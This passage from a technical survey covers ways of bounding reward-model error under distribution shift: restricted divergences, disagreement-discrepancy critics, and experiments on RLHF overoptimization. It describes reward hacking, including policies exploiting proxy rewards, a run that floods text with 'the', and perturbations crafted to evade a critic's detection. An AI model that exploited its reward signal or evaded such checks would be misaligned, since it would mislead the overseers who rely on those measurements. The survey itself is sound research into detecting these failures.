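In the Gaussian example, let $\Gamma$ contain every linear function of the reward feature. Linear functions are unbounded, but Birrell and colleagues extend the theory to suitable unbounded sets. The restricted KL is 0.5 nats, and the full KL is 13. The earlier bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ also holds with the restricted KL if $\Gamma$ contains all multiples of the error. If the learned weight on the reward feature is too high by 0.2, the restricted KL gives a bound of 0.2 points, which equals the actual change, while the full KL gives 1.02.

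Restricting KL does not make it more sensitive to rare responses. In the one-in-a-billion example, no choice of $\Gamma$ can raise the divergence above 0.15. An engineer worried about such responses would have to restrict chi-squared instead, with a $\Gamma$ containing functions that single them out.

When the set $\Gamma$ is too complicated for a formula, researchers train a neural network to serve as $g$. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (Birmpa and Hall, 2026) describes this use in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to tell real data from another network's output and choosing $\Gamma$ amounts to choosing the first network's architecture. When this method is used to measure drift, any $g$ that the training finds gives only a lower bound on the supremum, so poor optimization makes the drift look smaller than it is. Overfitting to the samples makes it look larger,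 unless engineers evaluate the network on fresh responses.

### Differences that change a decision

Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, start from a decision instead of a set of errors. For a loss $\ell(x,a)$ from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $x$, let $H(p)$ be the lowest average loss that any single action can achieve under a distribution $p$. One version of their H-divergence is

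$$H\Big(\frac{p+q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}.$$

The H-divergence is the extra loss from having to choose one action for both distributions. It is zero exactly when some action is optimal for both, however much they differ in other ways. With suitable losses, it becomes the squared MMD or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

For reward modelling, the action could be a choice of weights and the loss the squared reward error. The divergence would then measure how much accuracy engineers lose by using one reward model for both the old data and the new policy. In the example with the two perfectly fitting lines, the loss on each separate distribution is zero. The best line for the mixture is $8-n$, which is wrong by 2 points at every length, so the divergence is 4. This captures the misspecification that discrepancy leaves out, but only because the calculation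 uses the true rewards for five and six sentences.

Zhao and Cao (2023), in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy*, criticize the H-divergence because it evaluates each fitted model on the same data used to fit it. A flexible network can fit any small sample well, including one from the mixture, so the estimated difference may be too small. Their alternative fits one model to the combined data and compares its loss on the two parts. The R-divergence did well in their tests of whether two samples came from the same distribution, but it can miss the kind of change that matters here. The line $8-n$ has an average squared error of 4 on both the short and the long summaries, so the R-divergence is zero, even though the best slopes for the two sets are 3 and $-5$.

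### Too few test functions or too many

The Gaussian example shows how strongly the result depends on the test functions. If the reward error is again 0.2 times the reward feature, the average error rises by 0.2 points.

| Metric | Value | Limit on the change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.98 out of 2 | None, because the error has no fixed range |
| Wasserstein distance over all 101 features | 5.1 | 1.02 |
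| MMD, Gaussian kernel with $\tau=1$ | about $10^{-12}$ | None, because the kernel's functions do not include this error |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with $\tau=10$ | 0.30 | None, for the same reason |
| Whitened shift of the reward feature | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The whitened shift gives the right answer because its test functions match the error. Like restricted coverage, it doesn't account for preferences about style, so it misses any errors they cause. Adding all 100 style features to the set of test functions would cover linear preferences about style, but the whitened shift would then be 5.1 even when nobody cares about style, which would be a false alarm.

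Redko and colleagues illustrate the second problem with two intermixed samples. A linear classifier cannot separate them, but a nonlinear one does fairly well, so the estimated divergence is much larger for the richer class even though the data are the same. Zhao and Cao make a similar objection to searching a whole class for the worst case, since functions unrelated to either distribution can distort the result. The objection is fair when training would never produce those functions. But engineers seldom know which functions training could produce, and excluding one that turns out to be the actual error invalidates the worst-case guarantee.

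A common approach would be to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model, and compute MMD or the Wasserstein distance on the embeddings. The guarantee then holds only if reward error varies smoothly with the embedding, and nothing about the reward model ensures that it does. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in a single digit and have embeddings only 0.01 apart, while their reward errors differ by 5 points. The Lipschitz constant would then have to be at least 500, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 would allow the average error to change by 10 points. A harmless change of topic, meanwhile, could move the embeddings a long way. Using the reward model's own features fixes half of this problem, because the score is a smooth function of those features, but the true reward may not be.

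Averages can also hide rare failures. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 if every response moves by 0.1, but also if 1% of responses move by 10 and the rest do not move. The second change is more likely to move responses outside the region that the training data cover. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is even less sensitive, since changing 1% of the responses can move it by at most 0.014. With 1,000 responses from each distribution, that change would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. This insensitivity is reasonable for the average error if rewards have a narrow range, because 1% of responses cannot change that average much, but it is a poor fit when a few responses could do serious harm.

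Engineers can respond by adding test functions for particular failures. For example, a program that checks whether cited sources exist is a test function, even if the reward model's features carry no information about citations. Estimating the change in its average between $\mu$ and $\pi$ requires no density ratio or human labels. But these added functions cover only the failures that someone has thought of and can check automatically, and optimization against a reward model can produce others.

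## Experiments on classifiers: predicting error after a shift without new labels

Worst-case bounds are hard to check for a reward model because collecting people's true judgments of the policy's responses is expensive. They are easier to check for an image classifier, because a researcher can hide the labels of a new set of images, predict the classifier's error from the images alone, and then compare the prediction with the labels. In such experiments, searching over a restricted class of functions has produced bounds that almost always hold but are often loose.

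### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the same idea as discrepancy distance, which looks for two functions whose disagreement changes most between the old data and the new. They fix one of the two functions to be the classifier under test, $h$, since nobody needs a bound for every other classifier in the class. Let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ be the share of old examples on which $h$ and another classifier $h'$ give different answers, and let $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be the same share for new examples. The disagreement discrepancy is

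$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

If $h'$ always gave the true label $y^*$, both shares would be error rates. The classifier's error on the new data is therefore exactly $\epsilon_S(h,y^*)+\Delta(h,y^*)$. Labelled old data provide the first term, but the second requires new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the true labels with a critic, a second classifier trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible:

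1. Freeze the classifier's network and compute its features for the old and new examples. A smaller alternative is to use only its logits, the raw scores it gives to each class.
2. Train a linear critic on these numbers to give the same answers as $h$ on old examples and different answers on new ones.
3. Repeat this from several random starting points and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on examples held out from training.
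4. Add the critic's discrepancy to the classifier's error on labelled old examples, along with an allowance for sampling error.

With $n_S$ old and $n_T$ new examples held out, the resulting bound is

$$\epsilon_T(h,y^*)\le\hat\epsilon_S(h,y^*)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/p)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where hats mark estimates from the samples and $p$ is the allowed probability of failure. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of old examples, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old examples and 28% of new ones. The first two terms add up to 30%. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $p=0.01$, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points, so the classifier's error on the new data should be at most 33.4%.

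The bound is "almost" provable because it assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue this is plausible because nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail on the new data, whereas the critic is trained to show as much failure as possible. But they point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The theorem therefore replaces a question about the classifier's error with a question about whether a simple critic can reach a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true labels.

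### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical scans. The new data came from other hospitals, later years, different artistic styles, unseen subtypes of each class, or artificially corrupted images. They compared the bound with four methods that estimate error from the classifier's own confidence:

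- Average confidence takes the classifier's stated probabilities at face value.
- Difference of confidences adds the drop in confidence between old and new data to the old error rate.
- Average thresholded confidence finds the cutoff below which the share of old examples equals the old error rate, then counts the new examples below it.
- Confidence optimal transport measures how far the predicted probabilities on new data are from the mix of labels in the old data.

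The table covers classifiers that were not trained to make old and new data look alike. All figures except the percentages are in percentage points.

| Method | Average gap from true error | Prediction at least as high as true error | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
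| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, without sampling allowance | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

The confidence methods are designed to be accurate rather than cautious, so comparing how often their predictions stay above the true error is a little unfair. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore added a fixed margin, chosen on the other datasets, to each method's predictions. With a margin meant to keep 95% of predictions at or above the true error, average thresholded confidence had the same average gap as the critic on logits, and 94.4% of its predictions were high enough. But the rest fell short by almost 9 points on average.

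The critic's bound is loose partly because the samples are small. Some of the new datasets had only 68 test images, so the sampling allowance alone was at least 18 points. The rest of the looseness depends on the size of the critic's class. When Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic fewer and fewer combinations of features, the bound became tighter and eventually stopped holding. Around that point the critics also learned more slowly and less steadily, which gives engineers a rough warning that needs no labels.

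With the labels revealed, they also tested the assumption itself. Among shifts with at least 500 new examples, they confirmed it with near certainty in 55.7% of cases for critics on features and 25.7% for critics on logits. The other cases were inconclusive.

Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted that the method would fail for classifiers trained with domain-adversarial training, which adjusts a classifier's features until old and new examples are hard to tell apart. Checking whether a critic disagrees with the classifier distinguishes old examples from new ones with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's discrepancy. If the features make the examples hard to tell apart, every critic's discrepancy must therefore be small, even if the classifier's error is large. For these classifiers, the bound from logits held only 75% of the time.

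### Overlap between old and new data

Old and new data often overlap, and where they do, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the classifier on similar examples. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that this conflict makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They train another classifier to tell new examples from old ones and multiply each new example's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that it is new. Training then puts little pressure on the critic to disagree on examples that could have come from the old data.

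On most of the same image benchmarks and a dataset of online comments, this reduced the average gap of the logit bound from 15.3 to 11.9 points. The share of bounds that held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, and those that failed were too low by 2.9 points on average. With the full set of features, the gap fell from 28.4 to 25.4 points and 98.9% of the bounds held. Mishra and Liu suggest that overestimating the overlap could explain some of the failures.

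The method also assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier is wrong no more often on new data than on old data. This is reasonable for photographs from another hospital but doubtful for a policy trained against a reward model, because training makes responses the reward model overrates more likely, including ones that were already fairly common.

### A flaw in the critic's training loss

Training cannot directly maximize the number of disagreements, because a small change in the critic's weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so researchers minimize a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it perfectly, with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic, also maximizes the true discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and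 another common one are inconsistent when there are more than two classes.

The critic should disagree with the classifier on an image that is 1.5 times as common in the new data as in the old, because this adds more disagreement to the new data than to the old. With ten classes, however, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is smallest when the critic agrees on any image less than 1.8 times as common in the new data as in the old. The critic therefore misses some of the available disagreement, so the error bound comes out too low.

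Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer. For the image above, the combined loss is smallest at $q=0.4$, however the critic divides the other 60% among the remaining classes. If it gives all 60% to a single class, it disagrees with the classifier, as it should. But if it splits the 60% evenly among the nine other classes, each gets less than 7%, so the classifier's answer is still the most likely one and the critic agrees. This is a counterexample to Marchant and colleagues' claim that their loss is consistent for any number of classes. Their proof assumes that the critic's most likely class always has a probability above one half, which is guaranteed only with two classes.

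The new loss still did better in practice. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of classifier and shift. Among classifiers with domain-adversarial training, it reduced the number of failed bounds from 13 to 6. However, its bounds were looser. In a separate experiment with 17 pairs of old and new datasets, the bound reached 100%, and so was uninformative, for 7 pairs with the new loss and 3 with the original.

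Mishra and Liu consider the critic too pessimistic where the data overlap, while Marchant and colleagues show that it can miss disagreement there. Both can be right, because Marchant and colleagues ask whether training finds the worst critic in the class, and Mishra and Liu ask whether that critic is a sensible proxy for the truth.

### A critic for a reward model

The method can be applied to a reward model by treating each example as a pair of responses to one prompt and the predicted class as the response with the higher score. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also treats the two responses as classes to measure a reward model's confidence and accuracy under shift. With two classes, the original and repaired losses are equivalent and both are consistent.

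The critic is then a second reward model $r'$. Let $z=1$ if the original reward model prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $z=-1$ otherwise. On pairs from the preference data, the critic minimizes

$$\log\big(1+e^{-z(r'(y_1)-r'(y_2))}\big),$$

which trains it to rank them as the original does. On pairs from the current policy, it minimizes the same expression with the sign of $z$ reversed. The bound on the rate of wrong rankings is the reward model's error on held-out preference pairs, plus the increase in disagreement between old and new pairs, plus the sampling allowance.

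The summary example shows when this would work. The reward model's score is $3n+2$ for a summary of $n$ sentences, the true reward is $6n-n^2$, and the preference data compare only one- and two-sentence summaries. Suppose the policy now writes summaries of four, five or six sentences. The reward model then ranks every pair of different lengths wrongly. A critic with features $n$ and $n^2$ can use the weights 6 and $-1$, which reproduce all the reward model's old rankings and reverse all its new ones. Its discrepancy is 100%, so the bound correctly allows for total failure. A critic with only the feature $n$ ranks summaries in the same direction at all lengths, so its discrepancy is zero whatever its weight. If the reward model makes no mistakes on the old pairs, the bound without its sampling allowance would be 0%, although the actual error is 100%. As with restricted coverage, the method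 detects missing data but can miss a true reward outside the critic's class.

A limited literature search found no study that uses disagreement discrepancy to measure a reward model's reliability. Mishra and Liu leave the extension to language models for future work.

There is evidence that such critics exist. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Within each group, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was at most 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement between reward models also grew during reinforcement learning. None of these models was trained to disagree, so a critic trained to do so should find even more disagreement.

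Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more with each other, and they overestimated the quality of the outputs that the others scored highest. A critic built on the original reward model's frozen features would probably have the same blind spots. Engineers could build the critic from a differently pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that all their reward models shared some errors, even across pretraining seeds.

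The closest existing method uses a similar search to produce a training reward. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model to keep fitting the preference pairs while giving the policy a low score relative to a reference policy. During this fine-tuning, the policy is best-of-64 sampling under the current version of the reward model. They then train a new policy on the finished reward model, without a KL penalty. On a summarization task judged by a larger language model, they obtained these results:

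| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

A policy can evidently move far from the reference without becoming worse, although the policy here did little better than the ordinary method with a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the pessimistic model's scores predict error. Engineers could test this by measuring how much the two reward models' scores differ on each checkpoint's responses, relative to the reference policy's responses.

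### When the new data exploit the model's errors

The main argument for the assumption is weaker for a reward model. The true reward is still fixed in advance, but the new distribution depends on the reward model, because the policy moves toward whatever scores well. The error on the old data can also be misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a reward model trained with labelling errors was closer to the true reward on the reward-training data than one trained without them, but further from it on the data seen during policy optimization. The critic's discrepancy would then have to account for the extra error on the new data.

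Marchant and colleagues ran a related test on classifiers. They altered some of the new images by at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels, choosing changes that made the classifier wrong but kept the critic agreeing with it. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a more recently collected test set as the new data.

| Share of new images altered | True error | Bound with original loss | Bound with repaired loss |
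|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| 12.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 21.9% | 18.7% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |

The true error almost quadrupled, while both bounds barely changed. Marchant and colleagues ran each pair of datasets only once and warn against concluding much from any single pair. But across all the pairs, the bound also underestimated the error more as they altered more images.

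This attack is harsher than policy training in one way, because it used the true labels and deliberately avoided the critic's disagreement. A policy trained only on the reward model's score has no incentive to avoid disagreement from a critic trained afterwards, though it would if engineers added that disagreement to the training penalty. The attack is milder in another way, because a policy can write any text, while the altered images look almost the same as before.

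*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searched in the opposite direction, keeping two reward models fixed and training a policy to find responses that one scored highly and the other scored poorly. The two models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between their disagreement and the score from a stronger "gold" reward model was $-0.05$ on ordinary responses and $-0.70$ on the responses the policy found. Disagreement was therefore almost unrelated to quality until it was large. The disagreement measure also subtracts a multiple of the second model's score, so the stronger correlation may partly come from the second model giving bad responses low scores.

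### Pairs of responses and a growing shift

A classifier's error rate is an average over single examples, but a ranking error depends on which responses engineers pair up. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that accuracy on benchmark pairs can be misleading when the policy's outputs look different. Drawing pairs from the current policy avoids this problem, but late in training its responses to one prompt may be so similar that their scores nearly tie. A critic can then reverse many rankings with a tiny change in its weights, which would make the discrepancy large even though those rankings matter little. Pairing new responses with old ones would test whether the policy has improved, but it could miss wrong rankings among the new responses.

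Both responses must answer the same prompt, because the Bradley-Terry fit leaves a separate arbitrary constant for every prompt, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out.

Ranking error also does not measure the size of mistakes. To bound the average reward error, engineers would look for a critic that fits the old score differences closely and lowers the policy's average score as much as possible relative to the baseline. With fixed features and squared error, the solution is linear restricted coverage multiplied by the error allowed on the old pairs, so there is no need to train a critic. Training one becomes useful for bounding ranking error and for neural reward models whose features can change.

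Preference data are also noisier than image labels. Eisenstein and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter reward models agreed with annotators on about 70% of pairs in two tasks, so the bound would start at 30%. A 20-point discrepancy would raise it to 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Some of the initial 30% reflects annotators' inconsistency, but separating it out requires repeated labels or a gold reward model. The overlap correction would probably help little, because a classifier can often distinguish a trained policy's long responses from old ones by style alone. Nearly every new response would then have a weight close to 1, leaving the original method almost unchanged.

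In the image experiments, the new distribution was fixed before anyone computed the bound. During reinforcement learning it changes at every step, so engineers would have to train a new critic for each checkpoint. Testing 100 checkpoints with a total failure probability of 1% means using $p=0.0001$ for each. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new pairs, the sampling allowance grows from 10.7 points for a single checkpoint to 15.2 points for each of the 100.

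*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that overoptimization is hard to detect without labels from the regions the policy is exploring. A critic needs only unlabelled responses from those regions, so engineers could run one throughout training. But each bound would describe only the current checkpoint, and Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments did not follow a distribution as it moved. Researchers would have to record the discrepancy during many training runs to find out whether it rises before the true reward starts to fall.

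## Experiments on overoptimization: how well KL tracks the loss of true reward

Since at least 2022, researchers have measured both KL and true reward as a policy moves away from its starting point. KL closely tracks the rise and fall of true reward when the training setup is fixed. But the KL at which true reward peaks depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimizer, so a KL limit found in one setup rarely applies to another.

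### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring true reward at every stage of many runs would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

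The optimizers in these experiments were best-of-N sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

This design makes true reward easy to measure for any policy, but it leaves out failures caused by human labels that differ from what people want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also warn that the results might not transfer to real training because reward models' scores are correlated with each other. If the proxy and the gold model share a blind spot, the experiment won't show any damage it causes.

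### The fitted curves

Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ roughly describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ roughly describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both coefficients differ between the two optimizers, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective.

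Setting the derivative to zero shows where the gold reward peaks. For best-of-N sampling, the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the policy loses its whole gain at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to locate precisely. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 55 nats, but if $\beta$ is a quarter smaller, it peaks at 403 nats.

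Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats of KL), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 responses (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted all sizes, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew, so the gold reward peaked at a higher KL with larger reward models. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which the proxies did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, but training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to it.

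Policy size hardly mattered. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is good evidence for using KL as a gauge, because an engineer could find the KL limit with a small policy and apply it to a larger one trained against the same reward model. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they caution that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

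### Reusing a KL limit

Setting a KL limit requires gold scores from an earlier run, because the KL and proxy reward curves do not show where the gold score peaks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary training dashboards, which show the reward rising and KL staying within its limit but do not show the decline in true reward. That decline stays hidden until someone runs a separate evaluation. The paper's evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments.

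KL may add little information beyond the step count, even when an engineer has gold scores from an earlier run. In the PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. An engineer repeating the same recipe could therefore stop at the same step and get nearly the same result. KL is more useful when the speed of training changes, for example because of a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that runs with the same KL had the same gold reward, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

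Later work shows how the limit depends on the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-N sampling and for policies that reweight responses by their scores. According to this formula, extra KL stops helping once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, and doubling the data raises $\log M$ by only 0.69. The formula levels off instead of turning down, so it predicts where improvement ends but not where harm begins.

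In iterated training, engineers repeatedly collect comparisons from the latest policy and train a new reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the average gold reward collapsed and became negative once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold reward even at high KL.

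The first and fourth rounds used the same optimizer, starting policy and reward model size, but the reward model's training data had changed to include responses from trained policies. A policy 200 nats from the reference could therefore be much closer to the reward model's data in the fourth round than in the first, and KL from the reference doesn't measure this difference.

Gao and colleagues had used their formula to predict the benefit of such rounds. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four only $0.29\,\beta d$. Wolf and colleagues also saw smaller gains after the third round, but their best runs restarted from the original policy each time, so they don't test this formula. Runs that continued from the previous policy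 come closer to its assumptions, but they did worst. After overoptimizing in the first two rounds, their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. The formula assumes short rounds, and these rounds had already gone past the peak.

### Why one limit does not fit two optimizers

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. At the same KL, best-of-N sampling had both improved and overoptimized more than PPO. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Each PPO update starts from the policy left by the previous one, so the changes accumulate.

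They give two reasons why KL is a poor common scale. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. A very small but well-targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while raising KL only slightly. The first kind of change would cause false alarms, and the second would cause missed failures.

Proxy score was a better common scale than KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two optimizers looked much more alike, though not identical. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-N's gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak. This suggests that part of the mismatch in KL comes from drift that the proxy doesn't reward, which restricted measures are designed to ignore. But proxy score, like KL, rises throughout training, so locating the peak in gold reward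 still requires gold scores.

Two runs with the same optimizer can also differ. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same initial policy began to exploit its reward at very different times under different training recipes. A policy that exploited the reward more often before training sometimes took longer to make the exploit its dominant behaviour.

### Heavy tails in practice

In theory, a policy can gain an enormous score with almost no KL divergence if reward errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model with Starling. The Pythia scores were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for the chat model's responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were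 ambiguous because one extreme value could have indicated a heavy tail.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would use the 13.35 nats of KL mentioned earlier and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. With the same KL, a policy could raise the score far more by always giving a response from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's own answers. Optimization under a KL penalty is therefore unlikely to favor strings like this one.

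Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the guarantee for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward. If both conditions held, true reward would not fall under optimization, yet it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true reward, so that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad. In the summary example, extra sentences both raise the reward model's error and lower the true reward. Kwa and colleagues also mention that a stronger search might have found heavy tails, or that the older reward models might have had them.

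To see how heavy tails would matter, they simulated best-of-$N$ sampling with $N$ up to 65,536. The proxy reward was the true reward plus an independent error. The true reward came from a normal or slightly heavier-tailed distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The error had a standard deviation of 1, except when it came from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. The KL values in the table follow from $N$.

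| Error distribution | True reward as $N$ grows | KL where the decline starts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rises throughout | No decline up to 10.1 nats |
| Lognormal or Student's t, in five of six combinations | Rises, then falls | About 3.6 to 5.9 nats |
| Student's t, in the remaining combination | Peaks near the largest $N$ | About 10 nats |
| Lévy | Never rises much above zero | No clear peak |

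Every row used the same optimizer and had the same KL at each $N$. At 8 nats, true reward was still rising in some cases, falling in others, and close to its starting value in the Lévy case. So even for a single optimizer, the safe amount of KL depends on the distribution of errors, which an engineer cannot observe without true rewards.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software automatically adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5 nats. At first the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward rose above a billion.

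Such text would be very improbable under the starting model, so the policy's KL had almost certainly risen far above the 0.5-nat target. The theorem describes a different failure, in which KL stays small. The run may instead show that an automatic penalty can increase too slowly. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the rule for the first such controller, which can raise the penalty by at most 2% per update. If the software used a similar rule, it would need more than 1,000 updates to make the penalty a billion times larger. Clipping the reward would have prevented the problem. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that every run with heavy-tailed errors ends this way.

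### Comparing proxy and gold scores by their distributions

An average score can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most in optimization. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores. Every 300 training steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen prompts with both the proxy and the gold model. They rescaled each set of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change how policies rank under it. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two rescaled sets, using a Gaussian kernel.

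In all four rounds, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL, with the steepest rise in the first round. This growing mismatch was harder to see from the average scores alone.

MMD can measure drift between policies, but here it compares two scores for the same policy's responses. Computing it requires a gold score for every new response, and anyone with those scores can see directly whether the average gold reward is falling. The method is useful for studying how a reward model fails, but it cannot be used to detect that failure without gold scores.

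The MMD between proxy and gold scores can also miss disagreement. If the gold scores follow a standard normal distribution and the proxy gives every response the negative of its gold score, the two distributions are identical and the MMD is zero, even though the proxy ranks every pair wrongly. Redoing the rescaling at each checkpoint also removes any gap between the average proxy and gold scores, which is often the main sign of overoptimization.

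Without gold scores, engineers could compare the proxy's scores on old and new responses, but this would not separate improvement from exploitation because both would raise the proxy's scores.

### Refitting the reward model with density ratios

The refitting method of Ackermann and colleagues uses density ratios to repair a reward model. They refitted it after every 100,000 training samples. For preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the weight of a comparison is

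$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy that wrote the responses.

Using these weights in full would discard almost all the data. A standard estimate of the effective number of comparisons divides the actual number by the average squared weight. Since each weight is a product of two density ratios, this average is $(1+\chi^2)^2$ when the divergence is the same for every prompt. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 comparisons. At a chi-squared divergence of 99, roughly that of best-of-200 sampling, these would be equivalent to about 28. This explains why they flattened the weights so heavily.

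The table gives the share of responses that an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred to the reference responses in each dataset. The new method refitted the reward model twice.

| Policy and task | Standard reinforcement learning | With refitting |
|---|---|---|
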